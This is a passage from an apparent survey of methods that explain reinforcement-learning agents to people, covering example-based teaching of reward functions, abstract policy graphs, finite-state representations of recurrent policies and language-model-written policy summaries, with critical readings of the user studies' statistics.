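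P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The teacher looks for environments in which the robot's best paths would lead the viewer to give the true weights the highest probability. It greedily adds whichever example raises that probability most, and stops after ten examples or when no further example helps.

For a viewer who reasons exactly, P(ξ | θ) is 1 if the path is optimal under θ and 0 otherwise. The approximate viewers compare the path they saw with the one that θ would have produced. Some keep θ as long as the distance d between the paths is below a threshold. Others never rule θ out but make it less likely as the distance grows, in proportion to e^(−λd), where λ sets how fast the probability falls. Huang and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

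- Reward distance is the amount of reward, judged by θ, that the observed path loses compared with the best path.
- Euclidean distance is the average physical distance between the two paths at each time step.
- Strategy distance is zero if both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging behind another car, and infinite if they do not.

They tested these models with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle. The program could choose examples from 21,216 environments. In many of them nothing interesting happened, but in three types of situation the car had to choose between two strategies: merging ahead of the other car or behind it, staying behind a car in front or changing lanes to pass it, and speeding up or changing lanes when followed too closely. The model of an exact viewer needed just one example, because every candidate reward would have produced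 a slightly different path in that environment. A person would be unlikely to notice such small differences.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could recall the car's two possible goals. After watching the examples, participants picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating was scored as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. The approximate model with Euclidean distance and a fixed threshold produced the best results, beating the exact model (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one, although they showed more examples. Across all conditions, the number of examples was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = 0.03).

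The p-value overstates the evidence because the researchers picked the best of five approximate models and then tested it on the same data. This model also did not clearly beat random selection. Another 28 people, who watched the car in eight randomly selected environments, scored lower, but not significantly (p = 0.23).

People who had seen one strategy but not its opposite did worse on the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither. After watching the car cut in ahead of others, they tended to think that it always would. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy behaviour directly, or first decide which strategy the car will use and then picture the path. Viewers may also have expected a fair selection of examples and taken the missing strategy as a sign that the car never used it. Showing only one of the second delivery robot's two clips carries the same risk. Someone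 who sees only the charging clip has a lower limit on c but no upper one, and may expect the robot to charge before every long trip.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a rule that once more examples stop making the true weights more probable, the program adds examples of any strategies it has not yet shown. In a further study with 53 participants after exclusions, the best model with this rule outperformed random selection without it (p = 0.049), but showing one random example of each strategy did not (p = 0.159). The first result is weak because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each of the six test situations also covered a different strategy, so the rule guaranteed that participants had seen an example of every strategy in the test. The harm from one-sided examples is better supported. Scores had a correlation of 0.83 with a measure that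 counted examples of the tested strategy as helpful and examples of only its opposite as harmful.

### Inferring goals or copying actions

Lage and colleagues asked what happens if a summary assumes the wrong kind of viewer. For viewers assumed to use IRL, they built summaries with SCOT, adjusted to fill a fixed budget. For viewers assumed to use IL, they connected states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spread known actions to neighbouring states. They then built the summary one state at a time, each time adding the state that would most reduce wrong predictions for the other states.

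They used three tasks: a 9×9 grid in which each tile's colour determined its reward, a small Pac-Man game, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent reads six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs. Simulated viewers of both kinds then tried to reconstruct each policy from each summary. They almost always did best with a summary made for their own way of reasoning, though in Pac-Man the IRL viewer did about as well with the IL summary. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, also found some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV that worked fairly well for both viewers, but none for the grid.

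Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people online for a study of the HIV and grid tasks. Each person saw one summary of one agent and predicted its actions in nine new states while the summary was still on screen. The HIV task disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers. The table compares people's accuracy with that of the simulated viewers on the same nine states. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid.

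| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated IL viewer | Simulated IRL viewer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | IL | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | IRL | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | IL | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | IRL | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, people made significantly better predictions with the IL summary (p < 0.001). When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% described looking for similar cases, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was for. In the grid task, the type of summary made no significant difference. 27% of participants described reasoning about rewards, 15% described copying, and the other answers were too vague to classify. The 20 people who reasoned about rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who copied. But even those who reasoned about rewards did no better with the summary designed for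 that kind of reasoning.

The HIV result fits the idea of matching a summary to its viewer, but the summaries also differed in format: the IL summary showed separate states, while the IRL summary showed three-step sequences. If the states within a sequence resembled each other, people looking for a similar case to copy had less variety to choose from. The effects in people were small even though the researchers had picked summaries and test states that produced a large gap between matched and mismatched simulated viewers.

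People were far less accurate than simulated viewers with matching summaries, perhaps partly because they used different features. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the grid, even though the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour. Others, in the HIV task, compared the overall shapes of the bar graphs. Neither IL nor IRL with the designers' features can predict what these people will infer.

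### Building up from simple examples

Three further studies by Lee and colleagues kept the assumption that people reason roughly as in IRL and tried to make SCOT's lessons easier to follow. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first tested whether SCOT's examples are the most useful for people. Their agents moved around small grids. One delivered a package and had to cross mud or go around it. Another could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step, and a third could head for either of two goals. The participants knew which features mattered, but not their weights. The researchers replaced the mud and other objects with abstract shapes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about those objects.

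In the first experiment, 54 people watched two or three examples per task and then had to give the best path in new grids. Those who saw SCOT's examples found it 61% of the time, compared with 65% and 67% for people who saw examples that should have been less informative. The differences were not significant. People also tended to rate SCOT's examples as less informative than the others. A demonstration that fixes several weights at once may be efficient for a program but hard for a person to interpret.

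The second experiment, with 108 people, tried two ways to help. The first was scaffolding, a term from education for support that brings a difficult task within a learner's reach. Lee and colleagues started with examples that left many reward functions possible and moved on to those that left few. The second was to remove irrelevant objects and make successive examples look alike, so that learners could trace a change of path to a single new patch of mud.

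Lee and colleagues called a test hard if few reward functions would produce the right path. This measure of difficulty worked well, as the share of correct answers fell from 89% on easy tests to 68% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones. Scaffolding, which orders examples from easy to hard, made no overall difference, and showing the same examples in reverse order worked equally well. On hard tests, people did better with five highly informative examples than with the easy-to-hard sequence (46% against 34%). Simpler visuals raised accuracy on hard tests from 31% to 45% but didn't help on the others.

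### Starting from what the viewer expects

Scaffolding may have failed because the alternatives SCOT uses differ from the ones people consider. SCOT derives its constraints on the reward by changing one action and then following the agent's policy again. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can produce strange alternatives, such as a robot that avoids some mud and then drives through the rest. A person is more likely to imagine a whole path that fits some belief about the robot, even if the belief is wrong.

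In one example, a robot's penalty for driving through mud is three times its penalty for taking an action. The viewer first sees the robot make a two-action detour around mud, which shows that the mud penalty is at least two actions' worth. It could be much larger, so the viewer might expect a four-action detour on the next map. Instead, the robot drives through the mud, which shows that the penalty is no more than four actions' worth. The second demonstration is useful because it contradicts what the first led the viewer to expect.

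The program chooses examples by modeling which reward functions the viewer still considers possible. It samples several of these and predicts the path the viewer would expect under each one in every candidate demonstration. It then shows the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining reward functions, updates the model, and repeats.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with their earlier one in a study of 216 people. The newer method raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall. Participants who saw the surprising examples also reported more mental effort. Introducing the reward's features gradually had no significant effect, perhaps because each task had only three. These results suggest that surprising examples can teach finer trade-offs, but that a fixed sequence may move on before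 people have understood the basics.

### Tests and feedback

A teacher can avoid moving too fast by checking what the learner has understood. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, divided the reward into small lessons, such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud. Each lesson starts with demonstrations, and then the learner has to predict the robot's path on a new map. A wrong answer leads to the following steps:

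1. The program shows the correct path beside the learner's answer.
2. It gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, with as little visual clutter as possible.
3. It sets another test on the same point.
4. If the learner fails again, it continues with tests and corrections until the learner gets one right, and then moves to the next lesson.

The program tracks the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of possible reward functions that each have a probability. Each demonstration raises the relative probability of rewards that fit it and lowers that of rewards that contradict it, with larger reductions for those further from fitting. The program also uses wrong test answers to update its estimate of the learner's beliefs, so it can reverse an earlier assumption that the lesson had worked. SCOT's exact learner cannot account for such a mistake because it has already ruled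 out the rewards that would explain it.

The researchers recruited 206 people and analysed data from 204, split equally between three ways of teaching. One group only watched demonstrations, another also took tests and saw corrections, and the third had the full programme with extra demonstrations and tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for every group, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in the harder skateboard task. Afterwards, everyone predicted the agent's path on six new maps per task. The researchers measured regret, the difference in reward between the best path and the participant's answer.

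Average regret was 0.42 for demonstrations alone and 0.24 for the full programme, a reduction of 43% (p = 0.027). The group with tests and corrections but no extra teaching averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where the full programme reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33. Some of the benefit may reflect practice at predicting paths, which the demonstrations-only group did not get during the lessons.

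The three groups rated their own understanding similarly, so asking participants whether a summary helped them would have missed the improvement. In the skateboard task, participants also found tests with corrections alone less usable than demonstrations alone (2.64 against 3.21 on a five-point scale). Several wanted more demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues suspect that participants were frustrated to discover gaps in their understanding without getting help to fill them.

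### Teaching with mistakes

Classroom research has found that students often remember a method better if they have to find and correct errors in worked examples. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested this approach with the delivery and skateboard tasks. All participants saw the same demonstrations and maps, and only the tests during the lessons differed. The control group predicted the robot's path, and a self-explanation group also wrote down their reasons. A third group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, and then gave and explained the correct path. Participants in any group who answered incorrectly saw the right answer beside theirs.

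The wrong paths came from the most common mistakes in the data that Lee and colleagues had collected, so they targeted beliefs that learners were likely to hold. In one case, many people had sent the robot straight through mud that it should have avoided, apparently because they thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two actions, when it was larger.

Narayan recruited 39 people, with 14 in the control group, 13 in the self-explanation group and 12 in the erroneous-example group. They took one test immediately after the lessons, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct paths on the first test (p = 0.528) or the second (p = 0.873). Average scores rose between the two tests in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.590).

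Narayan interprets the trend as a sign that explanations and erroneous examples improve memory, but the data can't support that conclusion. Only eight of the 13 people in the self-explanation group took the second test, so the group's average could have risen because a few weaker learners dropped out. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

The written explanations give better evidence about how people learn from examples. Two coders sorted 363 of them, and 15 of the 25 people who wrote explanations reasoned mostly about costs and rewards. Only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards did better on both tests than most other groups, as did people who reasoned this way in the grid task of Lage and colleagues. Thinking about rewards may help people predict an agent, or people who are good at prediction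 may tend to think this way. The tasks also encouraged reasoning about rewards, since they were small grids in which objects had costs and benefits. People may not reason this way when they know little about the task, since most people in the HIV study described looking for similar cases.

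## Abstract policy graphs: grouping the states an agent treats alike

A summary made of examples leaves viewers to infer which other situations the agent would handle the same way. An abstract policy graph shows them this by grouping the states that the agent treats alike. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced it in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* as a small diagram of a trained policy. Each node, or abstract state, stands for one of these groups and shows the action the agent takes there. Each arrow gives the probability that this action leads to another group.

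An agent treats two states alike if it takes the same action in both and then goes on to take the same actions, with about the same probabilities, at every later step. The delivery robot charges whenever its battery is low, but afterwards it delivers if it is carrying a parcel and fetches one if it is not. Its two low-battery states therefore belong in different nodes.

Someone with an abstract policy graph can predict several actions ahead, check whether the agent could get stuck in a loop, and see which features of a state don't affect its behaviour.

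### A description of one policy

Researchers also group states to help agents learn. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says this kind of abstraction should still allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and reduce the time needed for learning or planning. It produces a smaller MDP in which the agent still has to choose between actions.

Topin and Veloso build an abstract policy graph after training, for one fixed policy, so each node has a single action. The graph is therefore a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The delivery robot's graph would show that the robot charges when its battery is low, but not how much worse it would do by delivering instead. If the policy is bad, an accurate graph will reproduce its mistakes.

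### How APG Gen builds the graph

Topin and Veloso's algorithm, APG Gen, needs the policy, its value function V and a set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. Recordings from training will do. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every transition in which the current policy would have chosen a different action.
2. Sort the remaining transitions into one set per action.
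3. In each set, score how much each feature of the state matters.
4. Find the highest score in any set, ignoring plus and minus signs, and split that set in two according to the value of that feature. Score the features again in the two new sets.
5. Repeat step 4 until no score exceeds a threshold ε.
6. Make each set a node. The probability of moving from one node to another is the share of the first node's transitions that end in the second. An extra node represents the end of the task.

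The score is the Feature Importance Ranking Measure (FIRM), which Topin and Veloso took from earlier work on machine learning. For a yes/no feature f in a set c, it is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the set in which the feature is absent and present, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values V(s) in those two parts. Topin and Veloso use V because two states with similar expected returns probably lead to similar futures, and because comparing all future actions directly would take far more computation. Features with more than two values must first be converted into yes/no features, but the agent can keep using the originals.

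In the worst case, the running time grows in proportion to |F|² × n, where |F| is the number of features and n the number of transitions. Each split fixes the value of one feature, so a transition can go through at most |F| rounds of splitting, and the algorithm scores up to |F| features in each round.

### The delivery robot as a graph

Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of the robot's four dry-floor states. Sorting by action puts the two low-battery states in a charging set and each of the others in its own set. In the charging set, the average value is 4 when the robot is empty and 6 when it is carrying a parcel, so the score for "carrying" is (4 − 6) × 0.5 = −1. The score is negative because the value is higher with a parcel. At a threshold of 0.5, APG Gen splits the charging set in two, which gives four nodes in total.

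To add the arrows, assume that fetching and delivering sometimes run the battery down, while charging always fills it and leaves the load unchanged.

| Node | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| Full, empty | Fetch | Full, carrying (0.8) or low, carrying (0.2) |
| Full, carrying | Deliver | Full, empty (0.7) or low, empty (0.3) |
| Low, carrying | Charge | Full, carrying (1) |
| Low, empty | Charge | Full, empty (1) |

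A robot that starts with a full battery and no parcel will first fetch one. It then delivers the parcel with probability 0.8 or charges with probability 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities along the arrows shows that its third action is to fetch with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, charge with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or deliver with probability 0.20.

### What merging does to predictions

These predictions rely on the Markov assumption that the next node depends only on the current one. This holds exactly for the four-node graph. At a threshold of 1.5, however, APG Gen would keep the charging states together, and the single charging node would lead to "full, carrying" and "full, empty" half the time each. The predicted chance that the third action is a delivery would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, and the chance of a fetch would rise from 0.56 to 0.66. The graph would imply that a robot that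 charges with a parcel on board may then fetch another, which it never does.

Transition probabilities in a graph can therefore reflect the grouping as well as the environment. If a node leads to each of two others half the time, a reader can't tell from the graph alone whether the environment is unpredictable or the node combines states with different but entirely predictable futures.

### Features that score zero

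If none of the recordings include a wet floor, p₁ and the score for that feature are both zero. The score is also zero if the robot often drove on wet floors and they made no difference to its value, because q₀ and q₁ are then equal. The graph leaves out wet floors in both cases, but only the second gives any reason to think the robot can cope with them. The builder could tell the cases apart by checking whether the feature ever varied in the data, and could mark features that never did.

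A feature can also matter a great deal and still have a low score:

- **Rare features.** If the robot had a parcel in fewer than about 7% of its charging transitions, the score for "carrying" would be smaller than 0.5. APG Gen would merge the two charging states, even though their values still differ by 2.
- **Equal values.** If both charging states had a value of 5, the score would be zero, although the robot delivers after one and fetches after the other.
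- **Combined effects.** Suppose a state has a value of 6 when exactly one of two features is present and 4 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The average is 5 whether or not either feature is present, so both features score zero.

The threshold ε also needs to be chosen with care. Because √(p₀ p₁) is never more than 0.5, the score is at most half the expected change in value when a feature switches from absent to present. Topin and Veloso treat it as the full change, and suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. For the delivery robot that would be 0.1, which is low enough to separate the charging states.

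### Tests on a manufacturing task

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task. The agent has to make a particular item, and many items require others as components. Each yes/no feature records whether the agent has a certain item. In one small example, a node contained all the states in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and in those states the agent made item 1. This matched the rules of that world, where item 1 requires items 2 and 3, so a human operator could have used the node to check the agent's behaviour.

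For the main tests, Topin and Veloso generated worlds with 15 items, or 32,768 states, and checked whether APG Gen correctly classified each feature of a state as important or unimportant. It was right more than 93% of the time with data from 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time with data from 80%. These figures include unimportant features, so they would be less impressive if most features were unimportant in most states. Topin and Veloso attribute the errors to the order of the splits, since the algorithm always takes the highest score first and never reverses a split.

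The graphs predicted later actions correctly when the outcomes of actions were certain, but their accuracy fell gradually with each step ahead when outcomes were uncertain. The graphs also stayed small. As the worlds grew from 32 states to about a billion, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. However, the researchers kept the expected length of the task close to twice the number of items, and they suspect that the size of a graph depends mainly on how many actions the task takes. An agent with a more varied task might need a much larger graph.

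The tests favoured the method in other ways too. The policies and values came from value iteration, an exact planning method, rather than from a neural network with errors in its estimates. For the largest worlds, the algorithm had more than 250 million transitions. No people took part, although Topin and Veloso were planning a user study.

### Giving the nodes names

A graph of numbered nodes is of little use to someone who can't tell which node the agent is in. Saulières counts nine works that approximate a policy with a graph and 17 that use a decision tree. The graph-based works differ mainly in how they form and describe the nodes.

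In early related work from 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor studied Atari agents by mapping game states into a space where states in the same region led to similar behaviour, and grouping the states by region. According to Topin and Veloso, a person then had to work out what the states in each group had in common.

In their 2017 work on robot controllers, Hayes and Shah instead described states with predicates, which are yes/no statements such as "the battery is low". An operator supplies the predicates, and the system records how often the robot takes each action under each combination of them. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe the three kinds of question this system can be used to answer: when the robot takes a certain action, why it took an action in a certain state, and what it will do under given conditions.

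If someone asked the delivery robot when it charges, it would first find two combinations, "battery low and carrying" and "battery low and not carrying". Boolean algebra reduces these to "when the battery is low". Such answers are easy to read, but they cover only the immediate action. The predicates also have to include whatever the policy responds to. If the operator had left out the battery, the robot would appear to charge at random.

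McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, found that Hayes and Shah's method often had nothing to say about a large group of states, because it used a predicate only if it was true in all of them. One exception was enough to rule it out. Their own system, whose name stands for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries, forms the groups first and adds the words afterwards:

1. Record up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, including the value of each state.
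2. Group similar steps with CLTree, a method that trains a decision tree to tell real data from artificial points scattered evenly among them. Cutting the tree at different heights gives graphs of different sizes.
3. Describe each node using the predicates that are true in more than a set share of its states, joined by "and" or "or".
4. Attach actions and probabilities to the arrows, so that a node can have several actions.
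5. Highlight the 10% of nodes in which the agent's choice of action has the lowest average entropy, following Huang and colleagues' definition of critical states.

The wording of the labels does not affect the grouping, so a poorly chosen predicate makes a node harder to understand but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some labels give little information. In the CartPole task, the label for one group of states describes the cart as "either moving left or right".

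### Can people read the graphs?

McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS on Mountain Car, a task in which a car at the bottom of a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag on the right and has to build momentum by rolling back and forth. Online participants saw a still image of the car with one of three graphs or no graph. They first chose the node that matched the image. The researchers then told them the right node and asked what the car would do next.

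| Graph | Responses | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger gap, 80% versus 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took the longest. People without a graph did far worse than the 33% expected from random guessing among three actions, presumably because they thought the car would drive straight towards the flag.

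The result is good evidence that people can use a graph with written labels, but weak evidence that CAPS groups states better. Neither of the other graphs had written labels, so the words alone could explain the difference. Participants could also see the graph and knew the right node when they chose an action, so the second question mostly tested whether they could read an arrow. McCalmon and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the car's behaviour after the graph was taken away.

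A journal version, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), also labels each node with the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. A neural network estimates the risk of failure in each state, and the node displays the average, so a few dangerous states could go unnoticed in a large node that is otherwise safe. The method also lets users ask what would happen if the agent took a different action in a critical node.

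Liu and colleagues tried this version with students, who rated their confidence in understanding the agent before and after using the graph. In Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students became more confident and 8 became less confident. In a simple grid task, 15 of 51 became more confident and 10 became less confident. The paper's abstract reports an increase for 68.2% of users, which is higher than either result. The study had no comparison group, and students can become more confident without understanding the agent better. Liu and colleagues noticed that people who were confident at the start tended not to rely on the graph, and that many of them misjudged how many steps the agent would take.

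### Size against fidelity

Merging states makes a graph easier to read but usually less accurate. CAPS chooses a size by minimising

ζ(C) + (1/|C|) Σ H(Π(c)) + α|C|

where C is the set of nodes. The first term, ζ(C), is the average squared difference between each node's value and the value predicted from the nodes that follow it. The second is the average entropy of the actions within a node. The third is a penalty for each node, and α sets its size. In tests, the first two terms fell as the graphs grew, until further nodes brought little improvement.

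The first term is flawed because it predicts a state's value only from the discounted values of the following nodes, omitting the reward the agent is about to receive, which is part of that value. Even a graph with one node for every state would therefore show an error wherever the agent receives a reward.

More nodes do not always make a graph more reliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that a detailed description of states leaves fewer observations of each one. If CAPS divides 500 steps evenly among 20 nodes, each node has 25. An estimated probability of 0.20 then has a standard error of 0.08, so the true probability could easily be 0.10 or 0.30.

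Researchers usually measure fidelity as the share of steps in which the agent takes the action its graph predicts. McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks, and its fidelity matched or beat that of the two older kinds of graph in four of them. The exception was a simple grid, where Topin and Veloso's method could nearly memorise the right action for every state. Because this measure gives most weight to the states an agent visits most often, a graph could match 99% of an agent's actions and still be wrong about the few that decide whether it succeeds.

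A tougher test is to let the simplified model act on its own, so that its mistakes affect what happens next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents that acted from policy graphs behaved much like the originals.

### Agents with memory

The methods so far describe an agent's behavior based on the state of its environment. Many agents also have a memory, in the form of a recurrent neural network, so they may act differently in two situations that look the same. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned such agents into Moore machines, graphs in which each node is a memory state with one action. The agent's next observation determines the next node.

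To build the machine, Koul and colleagues train two small networks to compress the agent's memory and observations into lists of −1s, 0s and 1s and to reconstruct the originals from them. They insert these networks into the agent, retrain it to match its original behavior if necessary, and record which combinations of compressed memory and observation occur. A standard algorithm then merges memory states that are logically equivalent.

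For an agent that played Pong perfectly, this reduced more than 370 memory states to three, with ten kinds of observation and no loss of score. A given observation always led to the same memory state, whatever came before it, so the agent was not using its memory. The Bowling agent instead ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of moves, which Koul and colleagues say was not obvious from watching it play.

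The Breakout machine shows how a rare state can matter. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue. The simplified machine never pressed it and waited until time ran out, because the compression had not captured this rare moment well. Its best score was 423, compared with 773 for the original agent.

Small machines can also be hard to understand. Sequeira and Gervasio note that it is difficult to tell what the compressed observations and memory states mean. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the difficulty to merging, which put very different moments of a game into one node because they were logically equivalent. They returned to the unmerged machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. This left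 the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

In one test, the full Pong machine had 384 states but only one decision point. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. The observations that led to different loops looked almost identical. The ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each. When the researchers forced it to use the same loop every time, it still won every point.

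They did the same for six other Atari games, removing one branch at a time and restoring it if the score fell. In all seven games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. One Ms. Pac-Man machine went from 43 decision points to none. Someone watching these agents would naturally assume that they were reacting to the ball or the ghosts. Even an accurate graph would show them responding to what they saw, although they could score just as well without those responses.

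This finding applies to versions of the games without randomness, where a fixed sequence of moves can succeed. In LunarLander, which involves chance, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs shared so few states that the machines were hard to analyse. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their method may be inadequate for such games, or that the agents actually store many separate routines.

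### Graphs that attribute intentions

None of these graphs show what the agent is trying to achieve. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add this by having a person propose goals, which they call desires. Each desire is a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states, such as handing over soup when standing at the counter with a full bowl. The method needs only observations of the agent, not its rewards or values, so an outsider could use it to examine an agent whose workings are secret.

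They first check how often the agent reaches a state where it could fulfil the desire, and how often it then takes the right action. They tested this on agents that play Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. The agents were rarely in a state where they could fulfil a desire. In one kitchen layout, an agent never served soup when it could have, although it quite often fulfilled the other proposed desires when it had the chance. A second agent never reached a state where it could fulfil any of them, so the proposed desires explained none of its behaviour. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2022)* addresses policy explanations for whole teams.

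The intention to fulfil a desire d in state s is the probability that the agent will eventually do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the action a_d would fulfil the desire, except paths on which the agent has already fulfilled it. If the sum exceeds a commitment threshold C, the system reports that the agent has this intention. The system can then explain an action by showing that the action makes the desired outcome more likely. Raising C makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. If C is low, the system attributes intentions that the agent often fails to carry out.

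For the delivery robot, the intention to deliver is 1 in all four nodes, because every path eventually leads to a delivery. The measure has no time limit, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that is about to deliver from one that still has to charge and fetch a parcel. It also depends on the list of desires. If the list omits the agent's actual goal, the graph may link its actions to a different goal that requires the same steps.

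## Summaries written in words

Readers of a policy graph still have to put the agent's strategy into words themselves. Research on summarizing text distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy the most useful passages, from abstractive ones, which express the content in new sentences. HIGHLIGHTS is extractive, since each clip is a piece of recorded behaviour. An abstractive policy summary states the pattern in a sentence, such as "the robot charges whenever its battery is low". Readers then don't have to infer the pattern from clips, but the stated pattern may be wrong.

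### How SySLLM writes a summary

Earlier systems that described agents in words, such as Hayes and Shah's, filled in fixed templates. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, instead gave a language model a written record of an agent's behaviour and asked it to describe the whole strategy. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method and its tests. It works as follows:

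1. Run the trained agent for 50 episodes, or complete attempts at its task.
2. Turn every observation and action into a caption, such as "The agent is facing a locked door" and "move forward". In the tests, simple rules produced these captions from the game's data.
3. Put the captions and rewards into a prompt that explains the task and asks for a concise summary of the strategy.
4. Have the language model write ten drafts.
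5. Convert each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the ten lists, rank the drafts by their distance from this average, and pick the fifth closest.

Admoni and colleagues chose the middle of the ranking because drafts near the average tend to be general, while distant ones contain more detail about particular situations. However, this step compares the drafts only with each other, so it will not remove an error that most of them share.

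If the record is too long for one prompt, the model summarizes it in parts and then summarizes the summaries. The researchers did this for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, using five episodes per agent. The final summary could easily omit an event that occurs only once.

The tests covered nine agents, seven of them in small grid worlds. Three of these seven had to find a key and unlock a door. The first could see a 7×7 area and succeeded in 93% of episodes. The second was short-sighted, seeing only a 3×3 area, and succeeded in 77%. The third acted at random and almost never succeeded. The summary of the short-sighted agent describes it as following the wall on its right, a habit that a viewer might need several clips to notice.

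### Comparison with experts

Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries, following instructions similar to the language model's. Three students summarized each agent. The researchers split the summaries into individual claims and gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. The students also judged any claims the language model made that they had not.

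Admoni and colleagues report an average recall of 0.840 and an average precision of 0.839 across eight agents. Recall is the share of the experts' points that the generated summaries covered, and precision is the share of generated claims that the experts supported. The researchers conclude that the summaries contained little invented content, but this precision could mean that about one claim in six was unsupported, or that about one in three was only half right. Experts also disagreed about what belongs in a summary. For the agent with the wide view, the same generated text covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

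The experts could check claims against only two minutes of video, while the language model had a record of up to 50 episodes. So they might accept that an agent does something "consistently" without seeing the exceptions, or reject a true claim about a rare event. All three experts rejected the claim that an agent that had to find its way past walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The agent's behaviour could not show this, because it receives its view automatically at every step and has no action for checking.

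### What people prefer and what helps them

Admoni and colleagues then compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, which show important and varied moments. They recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 192. Each participant watched a two-minute video of one of the two trained door-unlocking agents and rated both summaries of that agent. The written summary scored higher on all eight measures, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

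In a second task, each participant saw only one type of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. They did this three times, once for each door-unlocking agent. Participants did better than chance with both types of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). The paper describes the written summaries as equally good or better, but the estimated differences did not all favor the same type, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two are equal. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the written summary were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

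Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behavior. Admoni and colleagues quote one who wrote, "I identified many strategies and code that the agent is using". But the language model had inferred these reasons from captions, without access to the agent's code or neural network. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), which presents another language-model method for describing policies, cites evidence that people prefer text to graphics regardless of expertise, but also that text can make them rely too much on AI.

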